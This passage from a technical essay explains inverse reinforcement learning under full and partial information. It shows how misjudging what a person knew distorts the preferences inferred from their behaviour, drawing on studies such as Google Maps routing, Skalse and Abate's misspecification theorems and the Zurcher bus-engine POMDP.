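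The number of states can grow very quickly. Six variables with ten levels each give a million states. Economists have found ways to avoid some of the computation. Hotz and Miller (1993), for example, first estimated the choice probabilities directly from the data, then used them to work out the values without solving the planning problem again for each trial reward. This is faster but less precise, because errors in the first estimates carry over. Researchers with very large problems often use neural networks to approximate the values.

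The full-information model also needs less input, because the observer doesn't have to specify what the person believed at the start or what they could have noticed on the way.

The largest published application, according to Rawat and Rust, is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). The model's states are 200 million road segments and its actions are turns. Every turn leads to one known segment, so there are no transition probabilities to estimate. The researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, which took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor. They compared the model's best route for each journey with the route the person took, and counted only exact matches as correct.

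| Share of routes matched exactly | Driving, worldwide | Driving, nine test cities | Two-wheelers, test cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Fitted reward function | 49.6% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Compared with the hand-tuned version, the fitted reward matched about 16% more driving routes worldwide and 24% more routes by moped and scooter in the test cities. The choice of fitting algorithm made much less difference. The new algorithm beat the next-best version of IRL by only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for mopeds and scooters.

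Giving every road segment its own adjustable reward helped much more. In the test cities, a simple weighted sum of road features matched 45.5% of driving routes, and a version with a separate reward for each segment matched 49.3%. These local rewards can represent real preferences, such as a preference for a pleasant street, but they can also hide mistakes in the map.

In the study's Nottingham example, the map data marked a useful road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. The hand-tuned penalties therefore steered people onto a long, narrow detour, but drivers kept using the gated road. The fitted model assigned the gated segment a large positive reward, which gives the right route and is a sensible correction to the map. But as a description of what drivers want, the reward wrongly implies that they like driving through the gate.

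A model can also match people's routes without having learned their preferences. The trips come from people using the app's navigation, so some of them may have followed a suggested route without preferring it. The model used typical travel times based on past traffic, so a driver avoiding today's accident would seem to prefer a longer road. The trips used for fitting and testing came from the same two weeks, so if roadworks closed a street during that time, a model that wrongly inferred that drivers dislike the street would score better on the test.

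None of this matters much to someone who only wants good directions next week. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between using IRL to copy behaviour and using it to find out what someone wants. For copying behaviour, a wrong reward function is fine as long as it helps the machine copy well. The Google Maps results are strong evidence that the full-information model can copy behaviour at a huge scale, but they provide little evidence about whether it can find out what people want.

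### When the assumption is reasonable

The full-information model is easiest to defend when three things are true. First, the person can see the state. A chess player sees the whole board, and a driver with a good live map sees most of what matters to a route. Second, feedback comes quickly, so false expectations don't last. A driver who misjudges a short cut finds out the same morning, whereas a poor choice of pension may not become clear for thirty years. Third, the person has done the task often enough to have learned from the feedback, so the model suits a commuter better than a tourist on the same road.

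The intended use matters too. Rawat and Rust attribute the success of one study of taxi routes in Shanghai to the predictability of road networks and to the study's modest aim of matching the routes drivers took. Predicting how the drivers would respond to a change would have been harder.

The assumption of full information can fail even in a task that meets all three conditions. Professional tennis players know the score, find out within seconds whether a serve has worked, and have hit many thousands of serves. Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong (2025) could take the reward as given, since a server wants to win the game, and this let them study what servers believe. According to Rawat and Rust's summary, the servers' choices of direction were not the best available, and Anderson et al. attribute this to distorted beliefs about how each choice affects the chance of winning. An observer who assumed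 that the players knew the true odds would have had to explain their choices in some other way, such as by a taste for serving wide.

### Three kinds of error

An observer who wrongly assumes full information can infer tastes the person doesn't have, miss tastes they do have, or overestimate how randomly they choose.

#### Invented tastes

Suppose 40% of the commuters in the earlier example have never heard of the toll road, and the rest take it on half their trips. The toll road's share of all trips is still 30%, so an observer who fits the full-information model still concludes that avoiding the toll is worth more than 11 minutes to a typical driver. But the choices of the drivers who know about the road correspond to $\theta = 0.31$, or about three minutes.

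The mistake matters when someone acts on the estimate. If the government abolished the toll, the full-information model would predict that the road's share of trips would rise from 30% to 58%. In fact, the drivers who know about the road would increase their use from 50% to 58% and the others would carry on as before, so the overall share would be about 35%. A sign telling the other drivers about the road might do more good than abolishing the toll.

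Observing the same people repeatedly can expose this error. If every driver took the toll road 30% of the time, about 17% of them would avoid it on five trips in a row. If 40% didn't know about it and the rest took it half the time, about 42% would. A rate that far above 17% is evidence that the model is wrong, but it doesn't prove that ignorance is the cause, since some drivers may hate tolls.

As with the Nottingham gate, a reward that is very large, attached to one place, and hard to explain often means that the observer has described the person's situation wrongly. In the Google Maps study, segment-by-segment rewards tended to highlight errors in the map data. An observer can also check for wrong assumptions about what the person knew, by asking whether an odd preference about one place would make sense if the person had not known something.

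More data won't fix the problem if the new data have the same fault. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that likelihood-based fitting tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, even when it isn't good for them. If a thousand people all take a detour because of the same out-of-date sign, the fitted model will assign a very high probability to people liking the detour.

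#### Missing tastes

A full-information observer can't learn how much someone wants a thing that isn't available, as the café example showed. In a fitted model, the likelihood is flat, so changing the weight on coffee doesn't affect the fit. The software will still report a weight, which is likely to be close to zero because many fitting methods shrink weights towards zero unless the data support another value. A reader may take this to mean that the person is indifferent to coffee.

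The simplest check is to fit the model again with a different starting assumption about the weight. If the estimate changes with the assumption, the behaviour contains no information about that taste. A weight that stays small under both assumptions is more informative, but it can still be wrong if the person never knew the option existed.

#### Inflated noise

If no preferences can explain a misinformed person's behaviour, fitting the model lowers $\alpha$ instead, as it would for the person who set out for the café and turned back.

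Suppose a driver with $\alpha = 3$ repeatedly chooses between two routes, one of which is better by 1 unit. When well informed, they take the better route 95% of the time. But on one day in five they are misled about which route is better, and then they take the better one only 5% of the time. Overall they take the better route on 77% of days, so an observer who assumes full information will estimate that $\alpha$ is about 1.2.

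This estimate also affects predictions about choices where the driver knows all the facts. If one route is better by 2 units and the driver knows it, they will choose the worse one about once in 400 trips, but the observer expects them to do so about once in 12. An assistant that used this model would greatly underestimate the driver's reliability and might overrule them when it shouldn't.

Careless mistakes should be spread fairly evenly over similar choices. Mistakes that come from missing information cluster, for example on days when an electronic sign is broken, and stop once the person learns the truth. An observer can therefore estimate $\alpha$ separately for when the person had good information and when they had bad information. If the two estimates differ a lot, part of the "noise" probably comes from ignorance.

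### How far a wrong model moves the reward

These examples show that the errors can be large, but not how large they must be. No observer has a perfect model of a person, but that would be tolerable if small errors in the model caused only small errors in the inferred reward.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study this question mathematically in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In their framework, the observer has unlimited data and assumes a model of how rewards lead to behaviour, but the person behaves according to a different model. The observer finds a reward function that explains the behaviour, and Skalse and Abate compare it with the true one using two standards. The weaker standard requires the same policies to be best under both rewards, and the stronger one requires both rewards to give the same ranking of all policies.

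| What the observer assumes | When the best policies come out right | When the whole ranking comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| The person is exactly optimal | Only if the assumption is true | Not guaranteed even if the assumption is true |
| Softmax over $Q^*$ | If the person takes the best actions most often in every state, and every action sometimes | If only $\alpha$ is wrong |
| Maximum entropy | No simple condition | If only the weight on randomness is wrong |

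The softmax model can meet the weaker standard even when the person's mistakes don't follow the softmax formula, as long as the best action is still their most common one. But a false belief breaks this condition. A coffee lover who thinks that the closed café is open will usually go there, so their most common action is a bad one.

(It may seem strange that a wrong $\alpha$ does no harm here, when inflated noise did so much harm above. The theorem concerns a person whose true $\alpha$ is the same everywhere. Assuming the wrong value then just stretches or shrinks all the rewards together. The misled driver is reliable on some days and unreliable on others, so no single $\alpha$ describes them.)

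A false belief that never changes is mathematically the same as a wrong transition function. The observer's model uses the true transitions, while the person plans with transitions in which going to the café leads to coffee. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies identically. They prove that if the observer's transition function is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one. Two reward functions that far apart are almost unrelated. The same result holds if the observer's discount factor is wrong, and researchers often choose that factor somewhat arbitrarily.

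This is because a small error in a probability can matter a great deal when the stakes are high. Suppose a person gains 100 if a gamble succeeds and loses 100 if it fails. The true chance of success is 49%, but they think it is 51%, so they expect to gain 2 on average when they would actually lose 2. An observer who knows the true odds sees them accept the gamble and wrongly infers that it is good for them. If the stakes were 1 instead of 100, the same error would hardly matter. The theorem allows for every possible reward function, including those with enormous stakes, so it provides no guarantee.

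Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the observed behaviour remove the guarantee for softmax and maximum-entropy models. Two people with opposite but very weak preferences will both act almost at random, so a slight error in measuring what they do could make one appear to have the other's preferences.

These worst-case results show that a large error is possible, but not that it is likely. The paper notes that some of them may no longer hold if the observer can rule out most reward functions in advance. The results also don't cover people who learn as they go, because the framework treats behaviour as a fixed rule that depends only on the current state.

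Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They first show that, when actions can vary continuously, a hypothetical person could behave almost identically to the observer's model and still mislead the observer about as badly as possible. This happens if the person departs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data. They argue that real people are unlikely to behave this way.

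They then prove that, under an extra assumption called strong log-concavity, the average squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average gap between the person's real behaviour and the model. The assumption roughly means that if raising some reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further won't make the action attractive again. The paper gives a simple navigation problem in which this natural-sounding assumption fails.

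For someone with false beliefs about transitions, the paper also limits the behaviour gap itself, to

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\Delta_P$ measures the largest error in the person's beliefs about what an action will do. The limit shrinks in proportion to the error, which is encouraging, but it can be too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, it is $1000\,\Delta_P$, so even an error of 0.01 allows a gap of 10. An observer who assumed that the person chose among the five actions completely at random would never have a gap of more than 1.6.

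In three small grid worlds, a simulated person chose between a nearby reward of 1 and a better one of unknown size across dangerous ground. Moves went astray 30% of the time, but the person thought this happened less often. The more overconfident the person was, the larger the error in the inferred reward, though small differences between the assumed and actual behaviour led only to small errors. The same pattern held for simulated people who cared too little about the future, and for simulated beginners in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft.

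They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them. They then tested observers whose models of the player ranged from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The closer an observer's model was to the real players, the better the observer inferred where they were trying to land.

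These results are less at odds with Skalse and Abate's than they seem. In each of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the observer had to find just one number, such as the position of the landing pad. A false belief then has few places to hide. Skalse and Abate allow the reward to be anything, and the Google Maps model, with 360 million parameters, is much nearer to that end. So an observer who is unsure what people know has a good reason to use a short list of plausible tastes, provided that the real ones are on it. (Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues measure error as the plain numerical distance between rewards. Two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still recommend opposite things.)

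In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied how accurately an observer must model a person's biases to infer their reward. In simulations with randomly generated problems and a driving task, assuming softmax choice when the person had some other bias made the inferred reward much less accurate. Assuming the right type of bias often recovered much of that accuracy, even when the observer had its strength wrong. If this carries over to ignorance, a rough model of what someone believes could be much better than none. The café example suggests the same, since an observer who merely allowed for a belief did almost as well as one who knew it exactly.

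An observer who can't model the person's beliefs could instead draw weaker conclusions from the behaviour. Kim and colleagues propose a method that does this without a model of people's mistakes. The observer sets an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour could fall short of optimal, then keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit. Adding people can only narrow this set. They also construct cases in which a maximum-entropy fit has a substantial error, even with a separate noise level for each person, while their own method's error can be made arbitrarily small.

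They developed this for people with different levels of skill, but a limit on the shortfall applies equally well to someone who is badly informed. In the café example, a coffee lover loses 1 by setting out, and a keen walker loses 1 by turning back, so an observer who allows for a loss of 1 would keep both explanations. The limit is hard to choose. If it is too low, the observer will rule out the true reward function, and if it is too high, the observer will accept almost any reward function.

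## Fitting the partial-information model

An observer who models the person's beliefs needs everything the full-information model requires and has to make five more decisions, each of which limits what the observer can infer from the fit.

### Decisions before fitting

The observer has to decide which facts the person can't see. Keeping the list short helps, because ten hidden yes-or-no facts make 1,024 possible states, and a belief must assign a probability to each. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) models an animal that looks for food in two boxes. The animal always knows where it is and whether it has just found food, so the only hidden facts are whether each box contains food now.

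The observation function determines how much each observation should change the person's belief. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives an example in which an operator can't inspect a machine but can see whether its products are good or poor. Suppose the operator is 90% sure the machine is in good condition and then sees a poor product. Worn machines make poor products 60% of the time. If good machines do so 10% of the time, the operator's confidence falls to 60%, but if they do so only 1% of the time, it falls to 13%. Replacing the machine at 13% may be sensible, but an observer who wrongly assumed the 10% figure would think the operator was still 60% confident, and might conclude that new machines cost the operator very little.

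The person's starting belief matters most when they act only once or twice, as in the café example, and less over a long record. Chang, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, prove for their model that the effect of the starting belief fades as observations accumulate. In their simulation, eight months of data brought the estimated probabilities close to the true ones, whatever starting belief they assumed. But the effect fades only if observations keep arriving. For example, someone who is sure that a café closes on Sundays may never go there on a Sunday and find out.

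A person may also be wrong about how the world works. The observer can allow for this by keeping two sets of probabilities, one for what really happens and one for what the person expects to happen. The real set determines which states follow which actions, and the person's set determines how they update their belief and plan. This drops the assumption of rational expectations, at the price of more unknowns. (All the methods below still assume that the person updates by Bayes' rule, so none of them can represent forgetting.)

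Finally, the observer has to decide how much they know about what the person observed. In Chang and colleagues' application, the researcher reads the same mileage records as the mechanic. In Wu and colleagues' task, the experimenter sees the same coloured lights as the animal. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) addresses a harder case, in which the noise is inside the animal's senses and nobody else can record it.

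### From a record to a likelihood

With those decisions made, the observer picks trial values for the unknowns and repeats four steps:

1. Reconstruct the belief path. Begin with the starting belief and apply Bayes' rule after each action and observation, using the person's own model of the world. If an observation is missing from the record, follow a separate path for each one the person might have received.
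2. Solve the person's planning problem over beliefs.
3. Compute how likely the person was to take the recorded actions on each path, and average over the paths, giving more weight to the more probable ones.
4. Adjust the reward and the belief parameters together in the direction that raises this likelihood.

Step 2 can use the soft Bellman equation again, with beliefs in place of states:

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)R_\theta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o P_\theta(o \mid b,a)\,V(b_{a,o}), \qquad V(b) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\sum_a \exp\{\alpha\,Q(b,a)\}.$$

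Here $\theta$ includes both the reward weights and the person's assumptions about the world. Changing a reward weight affects only the planning, but changing an assumption also changes the whole belief path, so the observer has to go back to step 1.

The café example shows how the averaging works. As before, the person either wants a coffee worth 4 or likes walking, the effort of each leg subtracts 1 from their reward, and $\alpha = 2$. The café is shut, but the person starts 50% confident that it is open. Before the last leg they look for a light in the window. A light shows 90% of the time when the café is open and 20% when it is shut, perhaps because a cleaner is inside. The observer sees the person walk on but doesn't know whether they saw a light.

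| What the person saw | Probability, given that the café is shut | Resulting belief that it is open | Probability that a coffee lover walks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A light | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.990 |
| No light | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.248 |

Averaged over what they might have seen, a coffee lover therefore walks on with probability 0.2 × 0.990 + 0.8 × 0.248 = 0.396, and a keen walker with probability 0.881. Starting from even odds, the observer gives coffee a probability of 31%. An observer who forgot about the window and left the belief at 0.5 would get 50%, and one who assumed full information would get 12%.

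The observer weights the two rows by 0.2 and 0.8 because the observer knows that the café is shut. The person doesn't know this and would have expected to see a light 55% of the time. Averaging the two beliefs before working out the choice would also be a mistake. The average belief is 0.25, at which a coffee lover walks on about half the time, so the answer would be 36% instead of 31%.

The person's choice is also evidence about what they saw. If they want coffee and walked on, the probability that they saw a light rises from 20% to 50%. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with missing data, uses this evidence. The observer uses the current guess at $\theta$ to work out what the person probably saw, improves the guess as though that were part of the record, and repeats. Exact EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but it can stop at a local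 peak, so it helps to start from several guesses.

One glance at a window creates two paths for the observer to consider, and 20 glances create more than a million, so in longer problems the observer has to sample from them.

### A person who knows how the world works

Choi and Kim study the simplest version of step 1. In their setting, the person and the observer both know the true transition and observation functions, and the record includes everything the person observed. This leaves only one possible belief path, and only the reward is unknown.

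Choi and Kim also assume that the person is exactly optimal. The person's policy must then be at least as good as every other policy at every belief, which gives infinitely many conditions. They check these conditions only at beliefs the person would reach, and only against policies that differ slightly from the person's.

Even Choi and Kim's simplest method can require too much computation. In a test problem called Heaven/Hell, one dead end in a maze gives a reward of 1 and another gives a penalty of 1, and the agent can find out which is which only by visiting a priest elsewhere in the maze. The method would have had to compare the agent's policy with 4.6 million billion alternatives. Choi and Kim cut the number to 3,260 using a theorem from Kaelbling and colleagues' work on planning, and the computation then took about six seconds.

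Choi and Kim judged a recovered reward function by computing the best policy for it and measuring how well that policy did under the true reward. They chose this over measuring the numerical distance between the two functions because very different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. When the observer had the agent's complete policy, the policy computed from the recovered reward did as well as the agent's in four of five test problems. In the fifth, Rock Sample, where a rover has to find out which rocks are worth collecting, it scored 13.4 points below the agent's 21.1.

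In a second set of tests, the observer had 2,000 recorded runs instead of the policy. Two of the three fitting algorithms matched the agent in all four of the smaller problems. In Rock Sample, it again helped to limit the reward to a short list of things the agent might plausibly care about. When Choi and Kim described the reward with 11 well-chosen features, these two algorithms scored 20.1 and 20.4, and the third scored 20.8. When they gave each of the 1,024 combinations of state and action its own feature, the scores fell to 17.8, 19.1 and −26.4.

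A recovered reward can score well and still be wrong. In Heaven/Hell, the true reward depends only on reaching heaven or hell, but the recovered reward gave a point for moves that traced the agent's route, first to the priest and then to heaven. This resembles the invented liking for the notice board, but here the observer had the correct model of what the agent knew. If someone moved the priest, an agent following the recovered reward would still have a reason to visit the priest's old spot.

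### A person with the wrong model of the world

Wu and colleagues use inverse rational control, which allows for the person being wrong about how the world works. It treats the person as doing what is best according to their own model of the task, and the observer infers that model together with the reward.

They tested it on a simulated animal foraging at the two boxes. At each time step, food appeared in the first box with probability 0.15 if the box was empty, and disappeared with probability 0.05 if it was not. The forager thought these probabilities were 0.20 and 0.10. Coloured lights gave an unreliable clue to whether a box had food, and the forager slightly overestimated their reliability. The forager's reward was 1 for food, −0.3 for pressing the button to open a box, and −0.4 for walking between the boxes.

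The forager's mistaken probabilities can change whether it presses the button. Suppose it emptied the first box two steps ago and ignores the lights. There is a 27% chance that the box has food again, but the forager thinks it is 34%. If only the immediate payoff counts, the forager expects to gain 0.04 by pressing the button, but it actually loses 0.03 on average. An observer who assumed that the forager knew the real probabilities would have to conclude that the press was a mistake or that the penalty for pressing was less than 0.27.

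Wu and colleagues used EM to fit the forager's assumptions and costs to 5,000 time steps of data, including the colours the forager saw. The estimates were close to the true values, and the inferred beliefs followed the forager's real beliefs well. The fitted forager expected food to appear sooner and last longer than the real one did, which should have made it press the button more often, but it also had a higher cost of pressing. These errors in belief and reward largely cancelled out, so the two foragers behaved very similarly when Wu and colleagues ran a second simulation with the fitted values.

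Kwon and colleagues extended the method to smooth movement, with continuous states, actions and beliefs. In their task, a firefly flashes briefly on a virtual plain, and the agent has to steer to that spot and stop. The texture of the ground shows the agent roughly how fast it is moving but gives no landmarks, so its uncertainty about its position grows as it travels. The observer sees the agent's path but not its noisy sense of its own motion.

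Kwon and colleagues first trained a neural network to act well for any parameter values in a wide range, giving it the values as an input. The observer can then try new values without solving the planning problem again. For each recorded path, the method samples 50 possible sequences of the agent's sensations, which the observer cannot see. With 500 simulated fireflies, each taking between 5 and 15 steps to reach, the method's estimates were close to the agent's true parameters. With fewer fireflies, the peak of the likelihood was further from the true values.

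Kwon and colleagues use the same parameters for how noisy the agent's senses are and how noisy the agent thinks they are, so their method can't represent someone who overrates their own eyesight. Wu and colleagues' method can represent that kind of mistake, because the experimenter has a record of the colours and can compare what they indicated with how the forager reacted.

Both studies used simulated agents that planned in the way the method assumes. They show that an observer with enough data can identify the right model in this family, but they don't test whether any model in the family describes real animals or people.

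### The same bus engines under both models

Chang and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to the same data, from John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher. Zurcher managed bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to replace an engine or continue routine maintenance.

In Rust's MDP, the state is the engine's accumulated mileage, which Zurcher can read. In Chang and colleagues' POMDP, the engine also has a hidden condition, good or bad. Zurcher infers it from how far the bus travels each month, since a bus with a bad engine tends to travel less. In the fitted model, a month of about 5,000 miles is nearly ten times as likely with a good engine as with a bad one.

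The log-likelihood has two parts, where $z_t$ is the mileage and $b_t$ is the belief about the engine:

$$\sum_t \log P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, b_t, a_t) \;+\; \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid z_t, b_t).$$

The first part measures how well the model predicts the mileage, and the second how well it predicts the decisions. The costs appear only in the second part. Chang and colleagues therefore estimate how engines behave from the first part, use the result to reconstruct the beliefs, and then fit the costs. This is convenient, but it assumes that Zurcher knew the same probabilities that the researchers found in the data, so the model can represent a person who is uncertain about an engine's condition but not one who is wrong about how engines wear out.

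They also simulated 3,000 buses for 100 months with known costs, to see whether each model would recover those costs. The costs are on the usual scale for softmax choice with $\alpha = 1$.

| | Simulated buses: true value | Simulated buses: POMDP | Simulated buses: MDP | Real buses: POMDP | Real buses: MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance cost, good engine | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
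| Maintenance cost, bad engine | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Replacement cost | 9.24 | 9.23 | 9.81 | 9.74 | 10.90 |
| Log-likelihood | | −262,973 | −301,750 | −3,819 | −4,495 |

The MDP has one maintenance cost for all engines, and in both data sets it was close to the POMDP's cost for a bad engine. In the simulation, the MDP also overestimated the replacement cost by about 6%. Chang and colleagues convert the estimates from the real data into 1985 dollars. Under the POMDP, maintenance at 300,000 miles seems to cost Zurcher about $28 a month for a good engine and $120 for a bad one, while the MDP gives about $99 for every engine.

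This difference would matter to someone selling engine inspections. An inspection is worthless under the MDP, because mileage is the only thing that affects costs and Zurcher already knows it. Under the POMDP, Zurcher could use an inspection to learn which engines are worth keeping.

The real data are weaker evidence than the table may suggest. The good-engine cost of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.3, and the difference between the two replacement costs is well within the margin of error. Chang and colleagues report that the POMDP improves the log-likelihood by 17.7%. They divide the improvement by the POMDP's log-likelihood, and dividing by the MDP's gives 15.0%. The log-likelihood covers mileage as well as decisions. The MDP ignored the strong relationship between a bus's mileage in one month and the next, so much of the improvement may come from better predictions of mileage. The "bad"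 condition might also represent something else that keeps a bus's mileage low for a long time, such as a quiet route, rather than a worn engine.

### The cost of planning over beliefs

A computer can solve a finite MDP in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning a fixed number of steps ahead in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. No polynomial-time method is known for PSPACE-complete problems.

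Planning is difficult because a plan must include an action for every possible sequence of observations. With ten possible observations at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps. Updating a belief takes only about $|S|^2$ operations per step.

When Choi and Kim's computer worked from recorded runs, it spent 79% of its time, on average, solving the planning problem again for each trial reward. Rock Sample has only 129 states, yet each fit took between two and nine hours. Computers have become much faster since 2011, but the Google Maps model had 200 million states. (The proof concerns the worst case, and many small problems are easy. The café example needs no more than a pocket calculator.)

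#### Rounding the beliefs

Wu and colleagues divide the possible beliefs about each box into a fixed number of levels, which turns the problem into an ordinary MDP. They argue that this may also be realistic, since an animal probably can't tell 70% confidence from 80%. But the number of combinations grows quickly as boxes are added. With ten levels per box, two boxes give 100 combinations and ten boxes give ten billion.

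#### Planning at sampled beliefs

Other methods plan carefully at a limited number of beliefs and apply the results to the rest. This works because the value of a given plan changes linearly with the belief. *Managing engineering systems with large state and action spaces* (2018) describes the aim of these "point-based" methods as finding a suitable set of these linear functions, which it calls α-vectors.

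The earlier example of the two shops and the notice board needs three of them. If $q$ is the person's belief that shop B is open, going to A is worth 2, going straight to B is worth $5q$, and reading the board first is worth $1.5 + 3q$ after subtracting 0.5 for reading it. Going to A is best when $q$ is below 0.17, going straight to B is best when it is above 0.75, and reading the board is best in between. A solver that sampled the beliefs 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 would find all three plans, but one that sampled only 0.1 and 0.9 would never find the plan of reading the board. An observer who relied on the second solver would treat people who read the board as making a mistake, which is the full-information error, despite using a partial-information model.

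Choi and Kim reduce this risk by sampling the beliefs the agent reaches under its own policy, which are the ones that matter for explaining its actions.

#### Training a network

Kwon and colleagues use a network to replace the planning, but a network can also replace the belief update. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, point to deep belief Markov models (Arcieri and colleagues, 2026), which learn to turn a history of actions and observations directly into an approximate belief. The observer then doesn't need to write down a full POMDP. But a trained network can be unreliable in situations unlike its training data, and its errors can look just like an unusual taste or a false belief.

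#### Asking a language model for the probabilities

When nobody can write down an observation function, for example because the record is a story in ordinary words, a language model can estimate the probabilities instead, as in Gelpí and colleagues' 2025 restaurant test. AutoToM, another 2025 system, also uses a language model to help choose which beliefs and goals to include. The observer still has to check the estimates, because a wrong one distorts the belief path just as a badly chosen observation function would.

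### How a wrong belief becomes a wrong reward

In the café example, the choice depended only on the person's belief multiplied by the coffee's value. An observer who thinks the person was half as confident as they really were will therefore infer that a coffee is worth twice as much to the person as it really is.

Zolnouri and Cayci study this kind of error mathematically, but in a different setting from the others in this section. People say which of two episodes they prefer, and a learner infers a reward function from their answers. The learner is the one with partial information. For example, a chatbot that learns from feedback sees messages and clicks but not the user's goals or state of mind. The learner estimates these hidden facts using a POMDP that it has learned from data and that is slightly wrong.

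Zolnouri and Cayci assume that people's answers follow the beliefs that a perfect reasoner with the correct model would form from the same record. They therefore don't model misinformed people. But the last part of their argument depends only on the gap between the beliefs behind the answers and the beliefs the learner used, so it should also apply to an observer who misjudges what a person believed, if the person's comparisons otherwise fit the model.

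#### From the model to the belief

The first result limits how far a wrong model can push the learner's belief $\hat b_t$ away from the correct one, $b_t$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat b_t - b_t \rVert \;\le\; \frac{1-\lambda^t}{1-\lambda}\,c, \qquad \lambda = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_O) < 1.$$

The distance on the left is total variation, the largest difference between the two beliefs' probabilities for any event. The number $c$ is proportional to the error in the learned model. The overlap $\kappa_P$ is high if the next state hardly depends on the present one, and $\kappa_O$ is high if different states produce similar observations. Both run from 0 to 1. The expected belief error never exceeds $2c$ when $\lambda$ is 0.5, however long the episode, but it can reach $10c$ when $\lambda$ is 0.9.

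In this result, old errors fade because the world keeps changing and past states stop mattering. If a hidden fact never changes, such as whether a library is open today, $\kappa_P$ is 0 and $\lambda$ can't be less than 1, so the guarantee doesn't apply. It doesn't apply to Chang and colleagues' bus engines either, because an engine's condition changes slowly. Their estimates give a $\lambda$ of about 2.5. Beliefs in these cases may still be quite accurate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

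#### From the belief to the reward

The second result limits the error in the inferred reward weights $\hat\mu$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

$$\lVert \hat\mu - \mu \rVert \;\lesssim\; \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\rho\sqrt{N}} \;+\; \frac{T B\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\zeta}} \;+\; r\sqrt{\zeta}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ the number of reward features, $T$ the length of an episode and $\varepsilon$ the average belief error. $B$ and $r$ are upper limits on the sizes of the features and the weights, respectively, and $\rho$ reflects how much a typical answer reveals. The constant $\zeta$ keeps the estimate stable, and Zolnouri and Cayci choose it so that the sum of the last two terms shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

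More comparisons reduce only the first term. The other two depend on the belief error, and cutting that error to a hundredth reduces their contribution only to a tenth.

The bound can be very loose, because $\rho$ falls exponentially as episodes get longer. In Zolnouri and Cayci's experiment, $1/\rho$ is about 10, but with episodes five times as long it would be about 22,000.

#### The experiments

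All the experiments used simulated data. In the first, Zolnouri and Cayci built random POMDPs with 20 hidden states and compared the beliefs from the correct model with those from a slightly altered one. Over 25 steps, the gap between the two sets of beliefs grew and then levelled off, and was roughly proportional to the size of the alteration. They used only POMDPs that satisfied $\lambda < 1$, so the test doesn't show what happens when hidden facts change slowly.

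A second experiment tested how well a learner could improve its model of the hidden states using a version of EM. The learner started with a model fairly close to the correct one and had 80,000 sequences of 200 steps. In 20 rounds, it reduced its error to about 42% of the initial value. Zolnouri and Cayci again chose POMDPs that met the theorem's conditions.

In the third, they added errors of between 0.05 and 0.30 directly to the beliefs and varied the number of comparisons from 10 to 50,000. More comparisons made the inferred reward more accurate, and larger belief errors generally made it less accurate. The measured errors stayed below the theoretical limit throughout.

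An observer who has recorded thousands of choices but knows only roughly what the person could see is much like the learner at the 50,000 end of that range. Recording more choices would help little, and it would be better to find out what the person knew.

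## Why behaviour alone does not separate beliefs from preferences

A person's choices often don't reveal what they knew, so finding that out takes extra effort. As the café example showed, only the product of the person's belief and the coffee's value affects the choice. A belief of 0.8 and a coffee worth 4 give 3.2, and so do a belief of 0.5 and a coffee worth 6.4. Observing a thousand more trips would give a more precise estimate of the 3.2 but wouldn't show which pair produced it.

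Economists call this a problem of identification. Data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would leave only one possible value for it. The trips identify the product of the belief and the reward, but not either one separately. The coffee could be worth 3.2 to someone who is certain the café is open, or 32 to someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it is.

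Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. The person may wrongly believe that it works, may have mistaken it for a different drug, or may like its side effects. The first two explanations involve false beliefs, and the person wants what they are getting only in the third. A good assistant would explain the evidence in the first case, label the bottles in the second and not intervene in the third, but a record of the pills taken could look the same in all three.

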